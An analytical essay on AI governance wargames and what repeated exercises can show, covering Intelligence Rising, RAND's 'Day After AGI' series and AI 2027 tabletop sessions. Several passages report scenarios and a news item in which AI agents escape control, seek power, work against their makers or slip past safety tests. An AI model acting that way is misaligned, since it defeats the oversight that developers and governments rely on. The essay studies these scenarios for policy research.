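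OpAnalytics notes that organisers usually combine the methods. Mouat also suggests grading results instead of recording only success or failure. One of his grades is "unfortunate success", which in this case could mean that China gets the weights but leaves evidence that directly implicates Beijing. He adds that chance can be a distraction when the game is about leaders' decisions. A researcher who only wants to know how Alphabet would respond to a theft can announce that the theft succeeded.

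### Intelligence Rising, from free play to rules

CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge centre where the game grew up, traces it to a three-person role-play in 2017 "which did not end well". For about two years the game was free-form, and players could choose almost any action. In 2019 a design workshop in Oxford turned it into a game with four fixed teams, numerical resources and a chart of technologies to develop. When the pandemic forced play online in 2020, the designers simplified the chart and added formal conditions for winning and losing. CSER gives practical reasons for adding rules: sessions became more consistent, a wider range of people could take part fully, and facilitators needed less expertise. (The British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) is a listing for a documentary of the same name, about a wargame by Marc Warner, whom the academic game's designers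 do not credit.)

Besides its two policy actions, each team assigns its AI "talent" to basic research or products every turn. The online version's chart has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the first level of the language lane, a team can build a text-completion product worth a point of budget or a propaganda tool worth a point of diplomatic power. New applications also bring "concerns", which are harms that players can use actions to reduce. The fourth and last level leads to *radically transformative AI*, which the designers compare with farming and the steam engine. This can be a goal-driven AGI or many AI services that together are as capable.

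A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe falls from 70 per cent with one team to 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three. A debrief might well conclude that it is dangerous for several actors to reach advanced AI at once, but the rule builds that danger into the game before play begins.

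The game never became fully rigid, because players could still invent policies, which facilitators judged on the spot. The facilitators differed slightly over how to handle nationalising a company and how to decide whether an advanced system was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this wargame a tabletop exercise and say its main purpose is teaching.

### What recurred in 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games totalling almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players, but five held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, had 20 to 60. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

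Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on the three facilitators' recollections. After each game, facilitators were meant to fill in a form describing the main events and rating eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and agreements. They did so for 17 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, gave each facilitator their own forms as a reminder. Each then separately listed what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, what storylines and behaviour had recurred, and how their own views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which the facilitators sorted their answers into groups. The recurring storylines filled twelve groups.

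Races were the most persistent pattern. When research was public, companies almost always competed to advance as fast as possible. They told governments that safety mattered while putting most of their researchers on more capable AI, and turned to safety late or tried to get governments to pay for it. Often more than one team reached transformative AI on the final turn. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few somebody used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Players sometimes paused at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better.

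Agreements to slow down or to build the technology jointly were rare and fragile. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated. Deals drafted hastily near the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict within minutes. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification.

Teams lost their lead through poor cybersecurity. The theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Late in play, one bloc often led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a single theft on the last turn could erase years of progress, and teams that had neglected security typically realized it only then.

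Sudden crises also changed the course of play. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of computing power, since military action there could cut off or capture the main supply of AI chips. Such disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it and increased mistrust. American elections could also disrupt diplomacy. When a Republican president succeeded a Democrat, the new president's team often dropped the old strategy, and other states stopped relying on American promises.

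### How far the rules explain the patterns

The three facilitators had helped design the game, ran every session, judged the players' moves and then wrote the article, drawing on their own recollections. Any of the patterns might therefore reflect assumptions they had built into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues make this unusually easy to check, because their table lists the relevant rule beside most findings.

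| What recurred | What the rules or facilitators contributed | What was left to the players |
|---|---|---|
| Governments reacted late | The designers made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early | Acting early, which they seldom did |
| Nationalising companies was easier in China | The American team had to pass extra checks standing for Congress or the courts | Whether to try |
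| China was steadier than the United States | Dice could change the American president every four years; the table lists no such rule for China | How to play each new leader |
| Treaty partners cheated | Facilitators could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or defect | The answer |
| No team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns | Safe deployment won the game, often on the last turn | The decision, with delay on offer |
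| China's government and company acted as one | The facilitator presented them as separate teams | Sitting together and planning jointly, without instructions |

The objection is decisive for the second row, where the finding restates a ruling, and nearly as strong for the third. This matters because the facilitators say the games made them more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. This was partly because players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. Players were responsible for some of that care, but dice rolls caused some of the disorder on the American side.

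The secret question about defection is a subtler case. It makes cheating an obvious option, even to players who hadn't considered it, though nobody has to cheat. The last two rows are better evidence about the players. Even so, a team on the final turn has no later turn in which to benefit from waiting, so its refusal to wait is weaker evidence than it looks.

There is some evidence that racing does not come from the victory conditions alone. Before the designers formalised those conditions, Avin and colleagues reported that players in almost all games pursued ever more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved destabilising. But the technology chart already existed by then, and most of the same people were running the games. Avin and colleagues also found patterns hard to identify in the free-form games and easier in the structured ones. Fixed rules could explain this difference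 by making games comparable, by pushing every game in the same direction, or both.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that by both designing and running the game they were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and that their three sets of recollections are not independent because they had swapped lessons for years. They also admit that the facilitators were alike in age, gender and academic affiliation, that players tended to be young, educated, affluent and from Europe or North America, and that the game gave start-ups too small a part. Players could represent OpenAI or DeepSeek by March 2025, when Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* described a session. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that facilitators earned a fixed rate for games with paying clients, though roughly half of the games were unpaid.

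In their defence, the designers can point to Saeri's structured procedure and to the players' expertise, which they say made the play more realistic. They also note that their 2020 technology chart matched the next four years of AI surprisingly well, even though they had deliberately made progress faster than they expected. That match supports their assumptions about technology, but it doesn't show that governments would behave like the players. Saeri's procedure kept the facilitators from copying one another on the day, but it could not remove the ideas they already shared. The forms may even have reinforced those ideas, since people who have rated espionage and agreements after a game are likely to remember those topics. Axios nonetheless wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. The game can't support that claim, because its designers arranged for companies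 to race ahead.

Better records would settle some of these doubts with little extra work. For each game, a note-taker could record the teams' orders before the facilitator resolves them, the odds and dice rolls, and a one-sentence reason for each ruling. Readers could then count how many agreements players reached, how many they broke, and how many of those breaches followed a facilitator's question, instead of having to interpret phrases such as "quite a few games". Dstl's order forms already capture part of this as a by-product of play. Outside observers could record things a facilitator might easily miss, such as a team changing its plan after seeing the facilitator's reaction. People who had no part in the design could also sort the transcripts without starting from the eleven themes. CSER says that it already surveys players before and after the game and observes them during it. Gruetzemacher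 and colleagues were also preparing a separate study based on surveys and interviews, but it was about how the game influences players, not whether the patterns depend on the rules.

Changing the rules would test that more directly. Some groups could play without the secret question about defection, with a Chinese leadership that can also change, or with a victory that all four teams share. If agreements collapsed about as often without the question, it could not be the main cause, although it would take more than a handful of games to tell. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask other teams to develop and run their own games on AI and compare the lessons. A game by designers who had never played Intelligence Rising, with Chinese players in the Chinese roles, would be especially useful.

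## What a series of games can show

Organisers often run the same exercise several times, partly in the hope that a recurring result is more than an accident. Whether repetition helps depends on what they want to claim. Suppose an AI in an exercise escapes its developer's control, and group after group of officials votes to shut down the data centres running it. The organisers could draw at least four conclusions, some of which need much more evidence than others.

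| Claim | In this example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome is possible | A shutdown could also cut off hospitals that use the same servers | One game, and a chain of causes that holds up outside it |
| A plan has a gap | No agency has the legal power to order the shutdown | The real plan, and a check with the people who would carry it out |
| People of a certain kind tend to choose something | American security officials usually vote for the shutdown | Many groups of such people, the same opening, and a record of every decision |
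| Real governments would do so | A president would order it | All of that, plus evidence that people choose in office as they choose in play |

Repetition matters most for claims about what people tend to choose. A single game can be enough to reveal a possibility or a gap. Predicting what a real government would do is harder, because if playing a game distorts people's choices, running more games will repeat the distortion.

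### What each claim needs

A game can show that an outcome is possible, but only if the outcome didn't come from a quirk of the rules. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, recalls a board game at the US Naval War College, where he chaired the wargaming department. A small Red force did heavy damage to a larger Blue fleet after five lucky rolls in a row, each with a one-in-five chance. The chance of all five was about three in ten thousand, and Rubel thinks the real factors that the dice represent would coincide even more rarely.

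Japan's naval staff got a more useful result in 1942, when they gamed their coming attack on Midway. Somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid on the island, as they later did. The question was useful even without a probability, because the staff could have responded by searching that stretch of sea more thoroughly. But their plan depended on surprise, and they ignored the question.

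Gaps in plans are the most dependable findings from games, because someone can usually check them afterwards. In a homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency learned that federal help after a disaster would not arrive automatically and had to be formally requested. Another game showed that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Once the games had exposed these gaps, anyone could confirm the first from the federal rules and the second from the services' budgets.

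Researchers who use games to show what people tend to choose have to specify which people they mean. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both ran Cold War games. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Someone who watched only one division could have seen the same behaviour in game after game and confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about how experts handle a nuclear crisis.

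Using games to predict what a government will do also requires some reason to think that players behave as leaders would. Rubel says players tend to be more aggressive than leaders because no lives are at stake, no field commanders are there to protest, and players don't have to provide for what comes after the last move. In Cold War games, the American side often lost its amphibious ships because players had left them in exposed positions. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) already treated escalation in games and in real crises as separate things to compare.

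Some games have predicted real events well. An article in War on the Rocks describes a series of American games about Vietnam whose findings stayed remarkably consistent even though the players, the design and the situation changed. In 1962, two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident, the first game led to the conclusion that American troops, once sent, would "be there for some time". This result is impressive, and it is harder to dismiss because the players and designs varied. But people retell games whose conclusions came true far more often than the others. A fair assessment of how well games predict events would need a full list of games and their conclusions, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

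### The argument over crisis games

Levine, Schelling and Jones argued about these questions in 1964 through RAND's internal mail. *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991) reprints their exchange. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine republished it because he felt the issues were still relevant.

Levine, the sceptic, objected that games combine "ersatz history", meaning a scenario that departs from present events, with "ersatz people", meaning players who differ from the leaders they represent. He doubted that this combination could produce even good hypotheses. Playing one scenario also makes it feel more real than the futures nobody played. His most practical worry was that many readers will take a game result for a confirmed policy conclusion if it is worded like one.

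Thomas Schelling replied that some things cannot happen inside one head or one team. He defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. Misunderstandings, bluffs, dares and bargains arise naturally only under those conditions. He also thought that games could reveal how obvious something is. An artist who hides a face in a picture can't judge how hard it is to find without showing the picture to someone else, because he put the face there. Similarly, an official who has drafted a warning to another government can't tell whether it is clear until somebody who didn't write it has to react to it.

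William Jones defended the scenarios. He argued that a game set three or four years ahead could start from current news and add only the equipment expected by then, since most quarrels between countries last that long. He did not think the results were perfect, but he knew of no better procedure and considered some worse, such as refighting the last war.

These replies are good arguments for holding games, but they don't really answer Levine's objection to using the results as evidence. A misunderstanding between two teams shows that one can happen, but it doesn't show how often one would. Jones's comparison with worse methods is a reason to prefer games for planning, but even if games are the best method available, their results can still be too weak to support a particular claim.

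Rubel explains how counting results across games to strengthen the evidence can go wrong. A large military organisation once built a system that combined the findings of many wargames and gave a finding more weight each time it came up. The system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts who had attended. Since organisers kept inviting the same people, an expert could raise a favourite idea at game after game and turn it into a "repeated finding".

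Even events that occurred in play may mislead when combined across games. Rubel imagines two games in which the same type of warship is sunk several times. One tests how well the ship survives near a coast. The other is about communications, and the umpires sink ships on purpose so that players have something to report. Together, the games seem to show that the ship is vulnerable, but the organisers scripted some of the losses.

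Rubel therefore advises collecting what different games reveal about a problem, such as a missing supply or an unclear chain of command, and ignoring how often each thing occurs. That is sensible for games that had different purposes. But he makes an exception for games designed from the start to be analysed together, and researchers have since built programmes of such games.

### Wargames as experiments

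In an experimental wargame, researchers run a game many times under controlled conditions to measure how people make decisions. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that political scientists can use wargames, either their own or old ones from archives, to develop and test theories. They stress the method's *ecological validity*, which is how closely the setting resembles the one in which people really make such decisions. For example, a group that has to agree on a response to a crisis is more like a cabinet than a person filling in a questionnaire.

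In the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020), players from government, the military, business and universities form a national security cabinet and face a crisis involving new technologies and nuclear threats. The organisers ran the game around the world for two years to compare behaviour across countries. In a Hoover Institution interview, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider says that when she published a series of games she had run for three years, she had to release the details of both the design and the data so that others could replicate it. She adds that the US Department of Defense doesn't generally release such details.

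*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) uses a game called Tantalus to study whether a threat changed someone's plans, which historians can rarely see. If one country threatens another and no attack follows, the threat may have worked, or the other country may never have planned an attack. In Tantalus, each player first chooses an action. Players then receive threats from one another, and anyone whose planned action draws a threat can change it before it takes effect. The game therefore records both what the player planned and what the player did after the threat.

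Booth and Reddie collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats of cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans. Players planning a cyberattack were just as likely to back down as players planning a conventional attack. Yet players made far fewer threats when they expected a cyberattack, as if they thought it inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that states may be neglecting an effective way to deter cyberattacks.

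The games provide much better evidence about players than a few crisis discussions could, because every game has the same structure and the researchers recorded each decision. They provide weaker evidence about states. Tantalus stops at exactly the right moment and offers players a chance to reconsider, which may itself suggest to them that a sensible player would. Real leaders seldom get such a pause, and they may lose their jobs if they back down. Booth and Reddie acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real policymakers, but reply that the alternative is, to some extent, no data at all. That justifies running the experiment, but it doesn't make the results any more applicable to real leaders.

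Experiments also need far more groups than most AI exercises have. Suppose that half of all groups would shut down a data centre if they didn't know who was behind an attack, and four-fifths would do so if they did. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 40 groups with that information and 40 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It is hard to find 80 groups of senior officials, so researchers may have to choose between a large sample and realistic players. Experimental games therefore tend to be short, simple and open to people who have never worked in government.

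### RAND's "Day After AGI" series

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have more realistic players but far fewer runs of each scenario. When the first report on them came out in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND wrote that his team had already held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. The sessions last two hours, so each had about 13 players on average. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise as well as those in the table. Gregory Smith co-wrote all four reports on particular scenarios, each with different colleagues.

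| Scenario | Runs | Players | Main findings | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots: China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then a US company says it has AGI and asks for government support | 6 | People acting as the president's security advisers | Government needs to be able to check claims about AI and to have a framework for working with AI companies | Smith and colleagues, October 2025 |
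| Robot Insurgency: a huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls | 4 | 50 people in the same kind of role, 17 of them current or former officials | The right response depends on who attacked; the US lacks a plan for shutting down affected systems | Smith and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Viral Uplift: a virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | 10 | 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists | Better biological surveillance and early warning is the most urgent need | Smith and colleagues, April 2026 |
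| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society: advanced AI disrupts the economy and society | 26 in total | People from government, business and civil society | Job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets | Smith and colleagues, November 2026 |

RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five exercises with interviews and a literature review to examine how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of AI where governments act too slowly. This is safer than relying on games alone, since an idea that comes up in play also has to make sense to practitioners.

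RAND's claims for the series are mostly modest. Smith and colleagues offer the Robot Insurgency results as "an initial view" of issues and options. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". But he also calls the sessions "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI, and says they yield signals about how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To detect such changes, RAND would need scenarios that differ only in speed and a way to score decisions. The note-takers in Robot Insurgency recorded issues, capabilities and plans, but these don't measure whether a decision was good.

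The series is useful for finding possibilities. In Robot Insurgency, two groups discussed what the public might do after learning that AI agents had spread through the world's infrastructure. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous robots and other connected machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck systems needed to end the crisis. In one run, players realised that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks, so the government could not rely on those networks to coordinate its response. These points are valuable, but a scoring system that rewarded repetition would rank them near the bottom because they came up in only one or two runs.

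The series also produced a list of likely but unconfirmed gaps. Players in all four runs wanted to shut down particular infected systems and noted that the government was poorly equipped to do so. They also wanted a channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI to be in place before any crisis. Current officials may know whether their agencies have such plans, but 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Their belief that a plan is missing is a good reason to ask the responsible agency, which may have a secret plan or confirm that none exists.

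The series is less useful for learning what a particular kind of player tends to choose, because the four groups were so different. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former officials. RAND sought a wide range of participants, which helps bring out more ideas, but this left only one run with officials alone, which is not enough to identify a tendency.

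The Two Moonshots results suggest that the choice of players matters a great deal. Smith and colleagues found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who put more weight on the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players' definitions of AGI also mattered, because they affected how much time people thought was left. An organiser could change a group's likely advice by inviting more people from one camp, without changing the scenario.

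These exercises may also not be games in the older writers' sense. Everyone sits in one room on the same side, so the exercises lack the separate centres of decision on which Schelling based his defence. The data are mostly what people said. Insiders call a discussion that passes for a game a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table", and Rubel says its results should not be given the same standing as those from a real game. His criticism of the military's counting system also applies here, since RAND plans to combine results from different scenarios to find trends.

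The November 2026 report by Smith and colleagues already does some of this. In nearly all 26 games, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers. The report's headline conclusion is that AGI-driven disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". Levine's warning about language applies to this sentence. The organisers gave players scenarios about economic disruption, and the players talked about job losses. These discussions are useful for listing worries and the policies that might address them, but evidence about how fast jobs will disappear has to come from the labour market.

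Smith and colleagues also hope that enough runs will let them judge which policies are best for the US government. Counting can't show this, because it measures a policy's popularity with players, not its effects. In Robot Insurgency, players went as far as suggesting weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse to fight the rogue agents. Even if every group had chosen such weapons, the game would not have shown whether they work.

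### How much agreement between runs is worth

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital once they knew they were facing a rogue AI. Suppose these were four identical decisions. What could we infer from them about the share of all similar groups that would decide the same way?

Call that share *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that all four groups make this decision is *p*⁴. The usual exact 95 per cent interval excludes values of *p* for which this chance is below 2.5 per cent. Solving *p*⁴ = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.40, so the interval runs from about 40 to 100 per cent. Four unanimous runs are therefore compatible both with a decision that nearly every group would make and with one that most groups would reject.

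| Runs, all with the same decision | Exact 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 to 100 per cent |
| 4 | 40 to 100 per cent |
| 10 | 69 to 100 per cent |
| 26 | 87 to 100 per cent |

The row for ten runs would apply to Viral Uplift if every group had made the same decision. Each group's decision counts as one observation, because people in the same room hear the same arguments and often follow the same confident speaker. Treating the 119 participants as separate observations would wrongly raise the lower limit to 97 per cent. A single dissenting group also changes the interval considerably. If three of four groups agree, it runs from 19 to 99 per cent.

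Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the groups are an independent, random sample. Smith and colleagues report that each run of Robot Insurgency had different participants, which helps. But the team sought out officials whose agencies dealt with AI or might be affected by it, then added people recommended by those it had invited and by RAND's own AI experts. Friends and colleagues tend to read the same articles and share assumptions. If one influential essay has persuaded most of a social circle that Washington must talk to Beijing about rogue AI, ten groups from that circle will mostly repeat the essay's argument rather than reach the same conclusion independently.

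A standard formula estimates roughly how much information is lost when runs are correlated. If *n* runs have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth fewer than three independent runs, and the lower limit for ten unanimous groups would fall from 69 per cent to roughly 26. Nobody has measured the correlation for RAND's exercises, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but zero is hardly realistic.

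Using the same scenario each time causes a different problem, because the results then apply only to groups that play that scenario. In turn 2 of Robot Insurgency, players learn that AI agents are responsible and are spreading around the world, which makes a purely national response look hopeless. More runs would measure the reaction to this story more precisely, but they would not show how officials would react if the agents had stayed inside one American company. Facilitators can similarly influence every group, for example if the same person leads all the sessions and always sounds interested when somebody mentions China. In the "Day After AGI" format, players discuss courses of action that the organisers have prepared as their "staff", so the groups may agree partly because they all chose from the same list.

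Analysts also make agreement between runs look more impressive when they read the notes after the sessions and pick out what came up repeatedly. Suppose there are 40 points that a group might raise, and each has an even chance of coming up in any run. On average, two or three of them will come up in all four runs by luck. An interval calculated from only those points is misleading, because the analysts selected them for their agreement. Analysts can avoid this by writing down before the first run which decisions they will count.

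RAND's plans for Robot Insurgency could easily become a proper experiment. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might have a capability that earlier groups wished for, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If the researchers tossed a coin to decide which groups received it, they could see whether it changed the groups' recommendations. Players could also write down their recommendations privately before the discussion, so that the researchers would have the views of 12 people and not just those of the most persuasive.

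### Two openings with opposite endings

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs a wargame it calls a tabletop exercise. Participants play governments, AI companies and others, while another player represents the AIs. One person played in two sessions, which had different openings and ended in opposite ways.

In the session called "Plan A", the American leadership was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", China's leadership was cautious and competent instead, and regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The other human players acted much as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

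The player attributes this to the two countries' unequal bargaining power at the start. The United States has more computing power and international influence. If talks fail, it can keep racing from a strong position and accept some risk that AIs take over, so China has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In "Plan A", China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When the roles are reversed, a cautious China has little to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't want a deal.

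Most of this argument doesn't depend on the game. Anyone can check how much computing power each country has, or question whether Brazil would give in. The sessions are useful mainly because they made the players work out what a cautious government could offer the other side. An organiser who had run only "Plan A" might have concluded that a pause is achievable, and one who had run only "Optimal China" might have concluded that it isn't. Each would have learned only about what could happen if a particular government were already cautious. The scenarios assumed that caution, so repeating them couldn't show how likely either government is to become cautious.

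Two sessions also do not prove that the opening caused the difference. The player representing the AIs drew their goals from a set that included both harmful and harmless ones, and another draw might have changed the ending. In "Optimal China", the AIs sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies missed this because their safety tests checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs would have avoided anyway. The story also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought that China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal earlier, and he wanted to try again.

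If the opening had no effect and each session were a coin toss, two sessions with different openings would still end differently half the time. Suppose the organisers played each opening four times, and the humans won every "Plan A" session and lost every "Optimal China" one. Chance alone would produce a complete split like this, in either direction, less than 1 per cent of the time. The organisers would have to use the same AI goals in both sets and move players between them, or the difference might come from the AIs or from one unusually good negotiator.

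## Who writes the scenarios

In "Plan A" and "Optimal China", the organisers decided before play began which government would be the cautious one, and no player could undo that choice. Every exercise involves choices like this. In AI governance, the groups that make them include forecasting groups, think tanks working with governments, and AI companies. They differ a good deal in how much of their work they let outsiders see.

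### Three kinds of author

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. After finishing the "race" ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

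This work drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Its writers say that researching the story and running these sessions forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are about advanced AI. The exercise now starts partway through the story, in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. The group chose this moment because it is the last one in the story that feels anything like a robust prediction. Sessions that start there can explore what might follow, but they can't confirm the forecast that leads up to it. The group also reports that "there are always cyberattacks" in these sessions, though the starting scenario already includes one.

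*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, the government department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa discussing scenarios set in 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had combined five speeds of AI progress with two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. They developed five scenarios from the 30 resulting combinations, deliberately favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them.

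Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The report's main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. A workshop with that agenda was unlikely to conclude anything else. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue that even a 5 per cent chance of such systems would make it irresponsible to have no plan, but that argument does not depend on the workshop.

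Much less is known about the exercises at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, Wilkins (2026) likens them to the Pentagon's war games, but he was retelling a report by Curi. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through potential scenarios, and that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. This sounds more like a tabletop exercise than a wargame.

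Curi also describes wider planning at several AI companies, which focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. The planners assume Democrats will move fast to shut AI down. They also expect a slowdown to hurt a fragile economy, and think too many open-weight models are already in circulation, a problem that most cybersecurity professionals think only more AI can solve. Each assumption may be correct, but together they make stopping AI look futile, a view that suits companies selling AI.

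| | AI Futures Project | CIGI and the Privy Council Office | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Donations; after publication, $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors | CIGI's general backers: the governments of Canada and Ontario, and its founder, Jim Balsillie | Presumably the company itself |
| Audience | Policymakers, AI companies, safety researchers and the public | Policymakers and the public | The company's own teams |
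| Reviewers | Hundreds of people, about 80 of them named | Workshop participants, who could comment on a draft report | None named |
| Published | The full story, two endings and five research supplements | The scenarios, a summary of the discussion and recommendations | Two sentences from a spokesperson |

### How an author steers play

An author can influence the outcome without telling any player what to do, for example by deciding who does wrong first. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the American players start as victims of a theft. But in the part of *AI 2027* that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the US Department of Defense learns at a meeting just before the theft that thousands of copies of the model could hack almost as well as the best humans, which it considers a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. If a Chinese author started the exercise at that meeting,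 the same theft would look like a response to a threat.

The list of roles matters too. On its fundraising page, the AI Futures Project gives "the US president, China, or the leading CEO" as examples of roles. The president is one person who may have to argue with a company, but whoever plays "China" represents an entire country, so no ministry can object and no laboratory can hide bad news from the leadership. Such a game will tend to portray China as unified, whatever the player believes about Chinese politics.

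Authors can also discourage an option while mentioning it. At the turning point of *AI 2027*, evidence suggests that the leading American AI is working against its makers. Pausing would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and the narrator says both "seem extreme and unlikely". If an organiser gave players that page, anyone who proposed a treaty would first have to defend it as realistic.

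Omissions are harder to notice because players can't complain about a crisis they never saw. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out the combinations in which AI is well short of AGI and people can't control it, reasoning that weaker systems are easier to control. They list runaway agents as a risk in one scenario but build no scenario around them. A real case of the kind they left out occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (2026). International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) adds that the escaped agents compromised the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

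### One data theft, three openings

Scenario authors can go far using only real events, such as a recent crime in South Korea. According to Curi, a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, and two banks reportedly suffered breaches. The American security firm CrowdStrike says the attacker also asked Claude Code, an American AI tool, for help finding places to sell the data.

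An American author might open an exercise like this:

> A hacker from China has used DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea, an American ally. You advise the president. Should the United States restrict Chinese models, impose sanctions on their developers, or confront Beijing?

A Chinese author could choose other facts from the same report:

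> An American company has accused a hacker from China of attacking South Korean banks. The company says the attacker used an American AI tool to help sell the stolen data. You advise the leadership in Beijing. Should China ask for the evidence, open its own investigation, or publicly reject the accusation?

A South Korean author would probably begin with the victims:

> A thief has the bank data of tens of thousands of our citizens. The attacker used AI models from both China and the United States. You work for the financial regulator in Seoul. Should you tell banks to block foreign models, ask both governments for help, or deal with the banks' own security first?

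The American and Chinese versions each leave out their own country's tool, Claude Code and DeepSeek respectively. The first wrong is a Chinese crime in the American version and an accusation from abroad in the Chinese one. In the Seoul version, both great powers are suppliers of the thief's tools, and the banks' weak security comes up for the first time. If ten American groups played the American version, most might recommend restrictions on Chinese models. Their after-action report would present this as officials' preference, even though the scenario's author had listed that option first of three and removed the fact that most complicates it.

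The three authors can all be honest, as each has written down what officials in the capital concerned would want to know first. An organiser could give every group all the facts, but would still have to decide which government the players advise.

### Americans playing China

Mirror-imaging means assuming that another country reasons as one's own does. *AI 2027* tries to avoid it at first. Its Chinese leader distrusts software companies, prefers manufacturing and looks down on American "post-industrial decadence". Then hawks in the Party convince him that he can't ignore the race to AGI, and he does roughly what a worried American strategist would do in his position. He pools the country's researchers, concentrates its chips in one place and lets his spies plan the theft of the leading model. The chapter's title, "China Wakes Up", implies that a Chinese leader who understood the situation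 would agree with American forecasters. Chinese leaders may come to think this way, but the story is not evidence that they will.

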